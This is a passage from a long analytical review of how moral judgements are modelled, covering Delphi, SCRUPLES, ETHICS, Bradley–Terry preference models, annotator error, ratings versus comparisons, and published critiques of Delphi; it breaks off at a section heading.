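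This assumption fits poorly with the rest of SCRUPLES, which kept divided votes as real differences of opinion. A worker who clicks at random will get a low score from MACE, but a worker with unusual moral views may get one too. The vetting came before the main annotation, so it may have kept some sincere disagreement out of the data.

Jiang and colleagues judged Delphi by a standard that did not depend on agreement among annotators. They combined 38 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, defined by characteristics such as nationality, gender, race and wealth, to produce 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group has every right and counted any disagreement by Delphi as evidence of bias.

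Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements, or about 105. The rate was highest, at 6.07%, for groups defined by wealth or class, where Delphi made some errors about both rich and poor people. Delphi agreed with every statement about groups defined by gender or sexual orientation. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", Delphi disagreed with 0.2% of the statements, or about 16.

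The declaration is a standard independent of the annotators' judgements. If most annotators doubted that homeless people have a certain right, a model that correctly predicted their doubt would still be wrong by the declaration. The test compares Delphi's answers only with the declaration, so it can't distinguish this case from one in which Delphi incorrectly predicted the annotators' views. It therefore measures something different from the 92.8% accuracy.

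Some of the 1.3% may not be moral errors. Saying that people from North Korea "have the right to" do something can mean that they are morally entitled to it or that their government allows it. In the second sense, disagreeing could be correct. Jiang and colleagues recognise the difference and call the two wordings "current world" and "ideal world", but they count disagreement with either as an error. Adding "should" removes most of the ambiguity and about five sixths of the disagreements. The remaining disagreements, which include statements about homeless people and people from North Korea, are harder to excuse.

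The team built Delphi+ to reduce these errors. Of the 78,131 public queries it added to the training data, about 13,000 concerned gender, 16,000 race and 30,000 other identities such as religion and nationality. Annotators saw Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Delphi+'s answers disagreed with 0.7% of the human-rights statements in their original wording and 0.1% when reworded with "should", about half of Delphi's rate in each case.

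The corrections came from crowdworkers, as the original labels had. The researchers' own values influenced the choice of queries, which they concentrated on subjects where they expected prejudice. The corrections halved the errors, which suggests that some of them came from gaps in the Norm Bank and not from views the annotators would defend. But annotators who see an answer first may accept it if it seems passable, even if they would have written something else, so this method is probably better at catching glaring mistakes than subtle ones.

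The team also built Delphi-Hybrid, which checks whether Delphi's verdicts are consistent with one another and with a set of rules. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-3 paraphrases the query, and a program splits it into parts. "Mass genocide for greater good" becomes "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good".
2. Delphi judges the whole query, the paraphrases and the parts.
3. Rules based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill", add verdicts of their own. Another language model supplies the likely causes and effects that the rules need.
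4. The program marks pairs of verdicts that conflict, for example when two paraphrases of the same act have different labels.
5. It drops some verdicts to reduce the conflicts, and the majority of those that remain decides the answer.

In the fifth step, the program solves a small optimisation problem, choosing which verdicts to keep so as to maximise a score. The score rises by 3 points for keeping Delphi's verdict on the whole query or on a paraphrase, by 1 point for keeping a verdict on a part or from a rule, and by 1 point for each conflict in which at least one of the two verdicts is dropped. Dropping the verdict on the whole query therefore raises the score only if it removes at least four conflicts. In the genocide example, Delphi's verdict on the whole query was neutral, but its verdicts on the paraphrases and on "mass genocide" were negative, as were the verdicts from the rules and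 the final answer.

Delphi-Hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged queries from the public website and 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. The correct answer to each difficult query was the majority label of five annotators, so making the verdicts consistent brought them closer to people's judgements on these queries. Delphi-Hybrid may have done worse on the Norm Bank because its rules are too crude for everyday cases, or because the original labels were inconsistent, in which case a consistent model cannot match them all.

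A demand for consistency makes sense whether moral labels express beliefs or attitudes. Two contradictory beliefs can't both be true, and expressivists can say that attitudes clash too. Blackburn's example is a person who thinks that if lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is also wrong. If this person disapproves of lying but not of getting the brother to lie, their attitudes don't fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that critics see this as incoherence, not a logical contradiction. But incoherence is still a good reason for someone repairing a dataset to look at the labels again. A separate weakness of consistency as a test is that a set of verdicts can be consistent and still cruel.

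### Mistakes in comparisons

In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues with robots and Atari games, annotators could choose one of two clips, call them equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted "equally good" as half a choice for each clip and left out the pairs that annotators couldn't compare. They also assumed that annotators had a 10% chance of answering at random. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the chance of an unexpected choice shrinks towards zero as the difference in scores grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however obvious the difference. Their formula becomes

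P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

Half of random answers are right by luck, so this is the same as assuming that 5% of the recorded choices are the reverse of what the annotator intended.

The change matters most when a choice strongly contradicts the other data. Suppose A scores 6 points more than B, and an annotator chooses B. The ordinary model gives this choice a probability of 0.25%, and training corrects the score difference with a strength of 0.998 out of a maximum of 1. With the 10% assumption, the probability is about 5% and the correction falls to 0.04. When the scores differ by only 1.1, the correction falls only from 0.75 to 0.61. Training therefore almost ignores choices that look like mistakes but still learns from surprising choices in close cases.

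The same assumption can cause a real minority view to be treated as error. If 95% of annotators prefer A and 5% sincerely prefer B, the formula fits best when the gap between the scores is as large as possible, just as it would if everyone preferred A and a few people had pressed the wrong key. The ordinary model would fit the same data best with a gap of about 2.9.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that Christiano and colleagues don't explain why they chose 10%, and it estimates the rate from data instead. Random answers match the expected choice about half the time, so if 97% of annotators make the expected choice in the most obvious cases, at most about 6% of answers can be random. Other researchers don't include a constant rate. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), the chance that a simulated annotator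 makes a mistake depends on the difference in reward. The researchers adjusted the formula until about 95% of the choices matched the assumed rewards. Most of the mistakes are then in close calls, whereas a constant rate also produces some in obvious cases.

In many of Christiano and colleagues' tests, the game or simulated robot task had a known score. An annotator who preferred the lower-scoring clip had therefore made a mistake by a standard outside the data. The backflip had no such score, so a mistake could only mean a choice that didn't match what the annotators themselves wanted. In both cases, the method assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answered at random.

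If the rate of reversed choices is known, a developer can also correct the loss. Let ε be the chance that a recorded choice is the reverse of the intended one:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier example, the model predicts a 75% chance of A. The ordinary loss is 0.29 if the annotator chose A and 1.39 if the annotator chose B. With ε at 5%, the corrected losses are 0.23 and 1.45. An annotator who really prefers A will appear in the data as choosing A 95% of the time and B 5%, so the average corrected loss is 0.29, the same as it would have been without mistakes. A single corrected loss can be too high or too low, but over many comparisons the errors cancel out. But a developer who sets ε too high will treat some honest dissent as error and exaggerate the majority's preference.

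Another remedy is to have more people label the same pair, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with their rankings. If each annotator has an independent 16% chance of being wrong, the majority of five will be wrong about 3% of the time. This costs five times as much as a single label.

The 16% is the error rate that would explain why InstructGPT's annotators agreed only 72.6% of the time, if every pair had one correct answer and every annotator missed it equally often. But if the comparisons express preferences, the same 72.6% is compatible with no errors at all, because people may have liked different answers. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreement in two later datasets reflected taste, which suggests that 16% would be too high for data of that kind. Estimating how many labels are wrong therefore requires a view about what would make them right, which can't be derived from agreement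 figures alone.

### Why a shared bias is harder to correct

Developers can correct for random mistakes if they know how often they occur. Suppose 80% of annotators, reading carefully, would prefer a candid reply to a flattering one, and accidents reverse 10% of the choices. The candid reply then gets 74% of the recorded choices, which is still a majority, and developers can calculate the original 80% from that figure and the 10% error rate.

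Now suppose there are no accidents, but half of the people who would prefer candour on reflection choose the flattering reply. The candid reply gets 40% of the choices. Collecting more comparisons only makes the 40% estimate more precise. A population in which 60% of people really want flattery would produce the same data, so no correction to the loss can distinguish the two cases. A liking for longer answers can distort comparisons in the same way.

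Quality checks based on agreement can make a shared bias worse. A tool such as MACE gives low scores to people who click at random, because they disagree with everyone else, but people who share a prejudice look reliable because they agree with one another. Relabelling by new annotators from the same group doesn't solve this, since they will confirm the old labels if they share the prejudice.

Egan's objection has a practical counterpart. Researchers who look for errors only by asking annotators to reconsider will miss any error the annotators would stand by. To find such errors, they need an outside standard, such as the facts, a different group of people or a document like the human-rights declaration. They then have to defend that standard, because someone who rejects it will see the correction as a new bias.

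### How often people change their own answers

Holding annotators to their own judgement is easier to justify, and repeating a question shows how steady that judgement is. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions gave facts such as the years of life each patient would gain, their time on the waiting list and their number of dependent elderly relatives. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and facts reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

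The researchers counted how often participants who saw the same pair repeatedly departed from the answer they gave most often. In the larger of two studies, with 52 participants in the analysis, they did so in at most 1% of answers for three uncontroversial pairs and in 12–14% for three controversial ones. The researchers report a range of around 10–18% for controversial pairs across both studies. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer to any repeated pair. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment on dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8–20% of participants changed their minds.

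Few of these changes look like slips. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in less than 2% of trials. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. For one controversial pair, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. Haste doesn't explain these changes, although some people may have wavered because they were tired or bored by the tenth session.

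People changed their answers most often when the choice was close. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact. For the controversial pairs, participants answered more consistently when their own weights put the two patients further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This evidence is partly circular, since the repeated choices also helped to determine the weights, but it fits the Bradley–Terry assumption that choices become less predictable as two options get closer.

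If people departed from their usual choice in at most 1% of answers to obvious cases, no more than about 2% of those answers can have been random, which gives less support to the assumption that a constant 10% of answers are random. However, these participants were carefully selected, and the researchers excluded any session in which someone failed an attention check. Christiano and colleagues' annotators typically spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips and may well have made more mistakes.

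The results also allow the test that Saravanan and colleagues proposed, which compares how often people contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other. On the three controversial pairs, two different participants would disagree 40–50% of the time. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the same participant, asked twice, would give different answers about 20% of the time. Somewhat more than half of the disagreement therefore came from lasting differences between people, and the rest from inconsistency in individuals' answers.

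When people waver, models of their individual judgement are also affected. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the predictions of models for the same participant. In the larger study, these models agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients. Models of an artificial participant who followed a fixed set of rules agreed on 88.6%, so more than half of the disagreement would have arisen even if people had been consistent. The remaining nine points probably reflect real changes in how participants chose. Models of two different participants agreed 73.4% of the time, only about six points less than models of the same person on different days.

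This is a particular problem for active learning, in which a program picks the questions whose answers should teach it the most. Those questions may well be close calls, where people's answers are least steady. Christiano and colleagues had annotators compare the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and this made the results worse in some tasks. They describe the method as a crude approximation and don't attribute the worse results to inconsistent answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that anyone using active learning for moral preferences should first consider how much people's answers are likely to vary.

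If a participant gives the kidney to one patient on Monday and to the other on Tuesday, a cognitivist who thinks there is one right choice has to count at least one answer as a mistake. An expressivist can say that the participant is torn and that both answers were sincere. Blackburn would ask whether either choice would survive more information and reflection, which repeating the question doesn't show. A developer who doesn't know which answer was a mistake can keep both and train on the share of times the participant chose each patient.

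## Which works better when the same judgements are modelled both ways?

Researchers can model moral judgements by asking people for verdicts or for comparisons. In the closest matched test, ratings of single answers and comparisons of the same answers worked almost equally well, but the test used general chatbot answers rather than moral cases. The evidence from moral cases is less direct, because the datasets that contain both verdicts and comparisons usually ask a different question in each format.

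### Moral datasets with both formats

For the commonsense part of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues used yes-or-no labels. Workers wrote one short scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which they don't. The model predicts whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. This question contains a threshold, so a label on a single scenario is enough to answer it.

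For pleasantness they used about 23,000 ranked pairs, because well-being varies by degree and a division into good and bad would hide this. They also considered having the model predict a number for each scenario, but gave two reasons against it. The first is that in utility theory, the numbers that represent someone's preferences have no fixed zero or unit, so no particular number is the correct one to predict. Doubling all the numbers and adding 10 leaves every preference unchanged, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer.

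The second, practical reason is that annotators using a coarse scale would struggle to separate scenarios that are about equally good. One pair in the dataset is about learning that you have cancer, either on your birthday or on your wedding day. Most people would probably give both the lowest rating, but the annotators could still say that the wedding day was worse.

SCRUPLES comes closer to a direct comparison, because the actions in its pairs come from the titles of the same Reddit stories that forum members judged. Lourie and colleagues added the pairs because separate verdicts would not show that some norms matter more than others. For example, it is good to say "thank you" but imperative not to harm others.

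Lourie and colleagues' models did far better on the pairs than on the stories. But the stories average more than 400 tokens and have five possible answers, while the pairs are of one-line actions and have only two. The actions were also paired at random, which made some contrasts easy. In one pair, all five workers thought it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

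Some pairs require little understanding of the situation because a single verb can indicate which action is less ethical. "Ruining" appeared 110 times in the training pairs, 92 of them in the action that workers judged less ethical. A simple model that used only words and short phrases reached an F1 of 0.643 on pairs but did no better than random guessing on stories. The difference in scores therefore probably has more to do with the length and complexity of the stories than with verdicts being harder to learn than comparisons.

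### How Delphi chose between two actions

The 2021 version of Delphi learned from both verdicts and pairs of actions. The pairs came from SCRUPLES and make up less than 2% of the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues reversed the labels, so that Delphi had to choose the more acceptable action instead of the less ethical one. They count 28,296 pairs, whereas Lourie and colleagues report 10,000. The larger number is probably right, since the verb counts in the SCRUPLES paper imply roughly 24,000 training pairs, close to the 23,596 Delphi trained on.

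Delphi chose correctly in 77.9% of the test pairs. Always giving the more common answer would score about 52%, and GPT-3 scored 55.0% at best. The language models that Lourie and colleagues trained on SCRUPLES alone had F1 scores between 0.720 and 0.783, which are roughly comparable to accuracy here.

Delphi did about as well as the best of these models and, like them, fell short of the estimated ceiling. It was much larger and had also learned from more than 1.3 million verdicts and statements, but neither its size nor the extra data seems to have helped much with the comparisons. To confirm this, we would need a version of Delphi trained only on the pairs.

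Comparisons can separate actions that would probably get the same verdict if judged separately. Delphi rated "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger". It also made mistakes that are hard to defend, such as rating it more acceptable to eat meat a week past its date than three days past.

When comparing two actions, Delphi read them together and wrote only "1" or "2". Because it didn't score each action separately, as a reward model does, its rankings could be circular. For example, it could judge lying to a friend worse than breaking a promise, breaking a promise worse than ignoring a call, and ignoring a call worse than lying to a friend. This may not matter to someone judging a single pair, but it makes it impossible to put a longer list in order. Delphi could also change its choice when the same two actions swapped places.

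### Preference models against imitation

In 2021, Askell and colleagues compared preference modelling with imitation learning more systematically, using language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their experiments included all five parts of ETHICS.

In imitation learning, the model trains only on the better text of each pair. Given two new texts, the method chooses the one to which the trained model assigns the higher average probability per token. A preference model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, also learns from the worse text.

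The preference models did significantly better on the pleasantness rankings, but the two methods performed similarly on the four parts of ETHICS with yes-or-no labels (commonsense morality, justice, duties and virtues). Askell and colleagues found the same pattern outside ethics. Preference modelling far outperformed imitation at choosing between summaries of an article, whose quality is a matter of degree, but barely outperformed it at judging whether computer code passes its tests. They explain that imitation works poorly on ranked data because the model must either learn from only the very best examples or imitate many mediocre ones.

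The baseline in these experiments was imitation, not a moral classifier, so the results don't show that comparisons are better than verdicts for modelling pleasantness. Imitation is also a weak baseline for that task. The model learns to write the more pleasant scenario of each pair, which may still be unpleasant, like biting into a sour apple. A sentence's probability also has little to do with how pleasant the event it describes would be.

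The two methods tied on the yes-or-no tasks because both learned verdicts from the same labels in nearly the same way. The imitation model learned to write the correct label after the scenario, which is close to what Delphi learned. The preference model compared two copies of the scenario, one with each label, so its Bradley–Terry loss amounted to the loss of an ordinary two-label classifier.

### Verdicts and rankings as preparation for another task

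Askell and colleagues also tested whether one format prepares a model better for new tasks. Careful human comparisons are expensive, so they first trained preference models on millions of pairs from public sources such as Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits. They then fine-tuned the models on small datasets, including the five parts of ETHICS.

They prepared the public data in two ways. The ranked version simply recorded that text A was better than text B. For the binary version, they turned every ranked pair into two comparisons between labels:

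- "GOOD: A" should score higher than "BAD: A";
- "BAD: B" should score higher than "GOOD: B".

Each example in the binary version contains only one text, so the model learns whether to call A good without seeing B. This version transferred better. Its accuracy was 5% higher on average after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, and 2% higher after 5,000. These averages include two tasks outside ethics, and results varied considerably between tasks.

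The result surprised some of the researchers, since a ranking contains more detail than a rough division into good and bad. They suggest that this detail is the problem, because a model that has learned a precise order has more to unlearn if the next task orders things differently. For instance, a model trained on Reddit votes might learn to put a witty comment above a kind one, which would make it worse at judging how to treat a friend.

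They checked this explanation with an artificial task. They put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order and trained models on versions of it scrambled to different degrees. Another model learned only whether each symbol was in the top or bottom half. All the models then had to learn the original order. The model trained on halves learned about as efficiently as one that had started from a moderately scrambled ranking. A model that had started from a nearly correct ranking did better, and one that had started from a badly scrambled ranking did worse. A ranking is therefore the better preparation if the next task orders things in much the same way.

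Unlike Delphi's verdicts, the GOOD and BAD labels record only which text in a pair was better, so one of two cruel comments would still be labelled GOOD. The experiment favours a coarser way of using rankings, but it doesn't test what would have happened if people had judged each text on its own.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Delphi, which had been trained on real verdicts, on the five parts of ETHICS, and it beat the best earlier results by 5% to 45% in relative terms. One part is the pleasantness ranking, so training on verdicts didn't prevent Delphi from learning to rank. But Delphi was much larger than the earlier models, and the Norm Bank already contained short scenarios from ETHICS, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the verdicts.

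### One set of comparisons and two ways to train

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* tests a similar idea on chatbot answers. The researchers split up each pair of answers, labelled the preferred one as a win and the other as a loss, and trained a classifier to predict the label from one answer alone. The classifier estimates the probability p that an answer would beat a typical alternative, and the answer's score is the logarithm of its odds of winning, ln(p / (1 − p)).

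The three replies about the ignored phone call, with the same annotators as before, show how this compares with a Bradley–Terry model.

| Reply | Share of comparisons won | Classifier score | Classifier score with C set at 0 | Bradley–Terry score with C set at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (nothing to apologise for) | 60% | 0.41 | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| B (ring back in the evening) | 70% | 0.85 | 2.23 | 1.55 |
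| C (rude, so apologise) | 20% | −1.39 | 0 | 0 |

The scores differ, but both methods put B first, A second and C last. A program that generates several answers and keeps the best needs only this order. The researchers argue that a reward model used this way doesn't have to predict the exact percentage of people who prefer one answer to another, which is the harder task the Bradley–Terry model attempts.

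The comparison covered more than 12,000 runs, using prompts from Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Each trained model had to pick the best of 500 answers. The classifier generally chose better answers, and it held up better when many labels were wrong. The Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. The annotators were simulated, with another reward model supplying the "true" scores. The chance of a wrong label fell as the gap between two scores grew, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The classifier's advantage is more striking because the data suited the Bradley–Terry model.

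The experiment compares two training methods that started from the same comparisons, so it doesn't test the effect of asking people different questions. The classifier's zero point marks an answer that wins half the time and doesn't measure acceptability. If most annotators preferred slashing a neighbour's tyres to poisoning the dog, the advice to slash tyres would get a positive score.

Reward models also improved when the simulated annotators compared answers to different prompts, especially if answers to the same prompt were much alike. When the researchers deliberately paired answers of middling and similar quality, the model often learned nothing useful from comparisons within a prompt. SCRUPLES already compares across situations, since it pairs unrelated actions at random. Someone collecting moral comparisons might get more useful data by pairing an ignored phone call with a broken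 promise than with a slightly different ignored call.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

A fairer test needs people to judge the same items in both formats. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected such data for chatbot answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and other qualities. They then chose the better answer and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. If both answers were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, they could mark both as invalid.

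Ratings resemble verdicts in that each number has a meaning of its own. On the 0-to-4 helpfulness scale, 0 means not helpful and 4 means perfectly helpful. In theory, a model of ratings can also predict comparisons. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* proves that the Bradley–Terry model is a special case of a model that gives each answer a range of possible quality levels.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They tested the models on RewardBench, a public collection of 2,985 tasks in which a model has to score the better of two answers higher. The safety tasks pair a refusal with an answer that complies with an unsafe request.

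| Training data and method | All tasks | Safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Comparisons, using only which answer won | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Comparisons, giving strong preferences more weight | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with weights | 93.7 | 94.3 |
| Comparisons, with a model that reads both answers and writes "1" or "2" | 90.0 | 93.1 |

The best model trained only on ratings and the best one trained only on comparisons differed by 0.3 points, which is too little to show that either is better. The comparison model came this close only because its training also used the strength of each preference, counting a strong preference three times as much in the loss as a slight one. The margin that Meta used for Llama 2 also draws on strength, but with it the overall score stayed at 91.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than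 whether the training method uses everything the annotators recorded.

RewardBench consists entirely of comparisons, which might have favoured the models trained on comparisons, but the model trained on ratings did about as well. It also scored highest on the safety tasks, the part of the benchmark closest to moral judgement. But the training data excluded unsafe content, so the safety scores reflect how well each model generalised to unfamiliar material. Models trained on moral cases might score differently.

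Like Delphi, the model in the last row of the table read two options together and wrote a number. In this test, that design did worse than scoring each answer separately. Wang and colleagues suspect that the task is harder because the model has to judge both answers and then compare them without being taught the separate steps. Delphi's 77.9% might therefore have been higher if it had learned a score for each action, though we can't infer how much higher from chatbot data.

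Ratings also made it easier to filter out poor answers, an advantage the accuracy figures don't measure. The predicted ratings mostly stayed within the scale, so a developer could discard every answer predicted to score below 3. The best Bradley–Terry model's scores on the benchmark ran from −33.50 to 2.654 and had no such cut-off. Wang and colleagues recommend ratings for filtering data and Bradley–Terry models for RLHF.

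### Do people give the same answer in both formats?

The matched test assumes that ratings and comparisons record the same opinion. In HelpSteer2-Preference they largely did. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated with the strength of preference at 0.90. But when two answers had the same rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. This supports what Hendrycks and colleagues worried about, that a coarse scale misses differences people can see.

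These annotators saw both answers while rating them, which probably made it easier to be consistent. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected the two kinds of judgement independently. People rated single answers from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. They also compared pairs of the same answers, choosing the better one or calling them equal. The researchers then checked whether the higher-rated answer had also won the comparison.

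The two formats gave inconsistent results for 58% of the 500 pairs that people judged. GPT-3.5, which judged about 42,000 pairs in both formats, was inconsistent on 59.4%. These figures include cases where one format produced a tie and the other a winner, so they don't mean that people reversed their preference more than half the time. They are still high, given that two random picks from three equally likely results would differ 67% of the time.

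Some of this inconsistency would have occurred within a single format. When a fourth person judged pairs that three others had already compared, they agreed with the majority only 62.7% of the time, even counting it as half an agreement when just one side called a tie. To isolate the effect of the format, we would also need to know how often the same people change their answers when they repeat the same task. Boerstler and colleagues measured this for judgements about kidney patients, but only with comparisons.

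The format itself seems to have had some effect. Bansal and colleagues found that inconsistent pairs tended to contain answers that people saw as close in quality, where a small shift in attention can change the result. In some of the cases they examined, annotators rated the more informative answer higher but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together. An inaccuracy is easier to notice beside an answer that gets the same point right.

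Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of several answers from the same chatbot. Human judges assessed the chosen answers against those of a reference model, again using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to the chatbot's win rate.

| | Judged by comparisons | Judged by ratings |
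|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 11.2 | 4 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 5.3 | 5 |

Each reward model came out ahead when the judges used the format it had learned from, by a large margin in the first column and a slight one in the second. A laboratory that collects comparisons and also evaluates its chatbot with them could therefore overestimate the benefit of choosing that format. Tests of moral models call for the same caution, because a model trained on verdicts has an advantage in a test like Delphi's and a reward model has one in a test like RewardBench.

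People may have further reasons to answer moral questions differently when cases appear together. In two well-known thought experiments, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. Most people accept diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, but reject pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it. Someone who sees only one case may just follow their first reaction, while someone who sees both may notice that each action kills one person and saves five, and then either make their answers consistent or look for a reason to treat the cases differently.

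It isn't obvious whether a model should learn the judgements people make when they see cases together or separately. Seeing cases together lets people correct inconsistencies, which is a reason to trust those judgements. But it can also exaggerate whatever differs between the cases. Ignoring a friend's call may look trivial beside lying to that friend, even to someone who would call it rude if asked about it alone. A person who asks a system like Delphi about the ignored call has only that case in mind, so the separate judgement is closer to what they want to know.

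Verdicts on single acts may also fail to predict comparisons because people don't judge a combination of acts by simply adding up their verdicts on each one. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) examines this in ten language models. Its benchmark contains 229 acts, each labelled by how good or bad it is. Three annotators relabelled the acts and agreed closely with one another, and their median label matched the original for 207 acts. The models then judged people described by two acts each, which gave each profile an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess.

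Adding up the labels would put a person with two mildly good acts (+1 and +1) ahead of someone with one very good act and one mildly bad one (+2 and −1), but all ten models favoured the second kind of person. They may have given more weight to an outstanding deed than to a clean record, which is a defensible moral view. A developer who added up the labels for single acts would have predicted the opposite order, even if every label was accurate.

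## What are the objections to Delphi, and how good are the replies?

The first objections to Delphi were to particular verdicts, which members of the public collected and mocked within days of its release. Researchers then challenged the whole idea of training a model to give moral verdicts. The Delphi team changed the system and how they described it, and in 2025 published a defence based on the work of John Rawls.

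### The public demo

The demo, Ask Delphi, went online on 14 October 2021 and let anyone type in a situation and read a verdict. The Allen Institute for AI's newsletter reported that people entered millions of queries in the first few weeks (AI2, 2021). GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* reported that Delphi agreed with people 92.1% of the time in the laboratory but only a little over 80% of the time "in the wild".

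Many of the answers that spread online were offensive. In Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan write that visitors could fairly easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts. Other answers were silly, such as the first version's verdict that it is immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children. When the cognitive scientist Jim Davies tried the demo for Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022), Delphi answered "It's okay" to telling a Christian that God does not exist, but "It is wrong" to telling a Muslim the same thing.

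People share an answer because it is bad, so these examples don't show how often Delphi failed. But an agreement rate just above 80% would mean almost 200,000 disputed answers for every million queries. Accuracy figures can also miss a double standard, because someone who checked only one of the two verdicts about God might find that verdict plausible.

The team added a disclaimer within days and soon required visitors to tick three boxes before asking a question. Some of the worst answers disappeared between versions 1.0 and 1.0.4. In a blog post, the researchers admitted mistakes and said they hadn't expected people to try so hard to expose Delphi's limits. Allen and Karlan think the team should have expected this. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its launch because of its racist and sexist tweets.

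Jiang and colleagues also changed how they described the system. In October 2021, they opened their paper by asking what it would take to "teach a machine to behave ethically". In the 2022 version, they wrote that they had taught Delphi "to make predictions about people's ethical judgments". Some of the objections apply much more to the first description than to the second.

### Moral judgements mixed with other advice

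The most systematic criticism, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), appeared a few weeks after Delphi's release. It begins with Delphi's training data. Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon. The first answer is health advice and the second reflects a religious rule, so neither is obviously a moral judgement. The word "should" is similarly ambiguous. "Should I do my homework?" can be a question about what I want, what would serve my goals or what the rules require, and only the last could be an ethical question.

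Jiang and colleagues reply that psychologists have found no coherent boundary between morality and convention, but this answers only part of the objection. It may justify putting rudeness and cruelty in the same dataset, but drinking soy milk with an allergy is unwise rather than cruel or unconventional. The coffee example is easier to defend if Delphi only describes opinion, since non-Mormons can still think that Mormons should follow their religion's rules.

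Even if philosophers can't draw the boundary between morality and convention, ordinary people treat some breaches of convention as harmless. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, gave Delphi 16 stories about odd but innocent behaviour, such as a man putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. People had rated such behaviour 0.2 on average, on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4. Delphi put 11 of the 16 in its negative class and none in the discretionary class. This may be partly because the negative class also covers bad manners and things people find disgusting, but a user who sees "wrong" can't know that.

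So the objection is sound, but better data could answer it. Annotators could record whether an action is unkind, unhealthy or against a religious rule, and a model could learn the difference.

Talat and colleagues raise a problem that is harder to fix. They doubt that a line of text can stand in for a situation, and cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality and in writing. Text can also be ambiguous, as in "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", where the cheeseburger may be the weapon or something the victim has. These problems matter little if the aim is to predict what people say about a sentence, but they matter a great deal if a program will act on the verdict.

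### Does a prediction prescribe?

The Delphi team maintain that their model only describes moral opinion. Talat and colleagues argue that it prescribes, whatever its makers intend, because it produces moral judgements and a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be. They add that the first paper often read as if its authors wanted the model to judge. It listed "judge" as the last of four requirements for machine ethics, and marked some of Delphi's answers as approximately correct because three of its authors thought so.

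Critics also see a contradiction in the Delphi team's wish for diverse judgements. Someone describing a society's morals expects conflicting views and should record them, but a person looking for guidance can't follow two conflicting verdicts at once.

In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues repeat that they designed Delphi to predict judgements "rather than prescribing a 'moral truth'". Logically, this is a good reply, because a report of people's opinions doesn't tell anyone what to do. But the objection still applies to an answer like "It's rude", which leaves out whose opinion it is.

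In one experiment, people who tried Delphi on a web page or through a humanlike robot rated its moral competence highly and considered it trustworthy. They marked it down for not justifying its verdicts and hesitated to rely on such systems in future. They seem to have assessed Delphi as a moral judge rather than as a forecaster of people's judgements, but without being ready to obey it.

The defence that Delphi only describes people's moral judgements is weaker when a program acts on its verdicts. Members of the Delphi team used it to choose sentences for a story generator and, with other researchers, to steer a program away from harmful actions in games. In each case the researchers decided that predicted opinion should guide behaviour, and they have to justify that decision on other grounds. The team also went beyond description when it counted disagreement with the Universal Declaration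 of Human Rights as error and built Delphi+ partly to reduce it. A pure description would keep any prejudice that the annotators held.

### The weight of an ox

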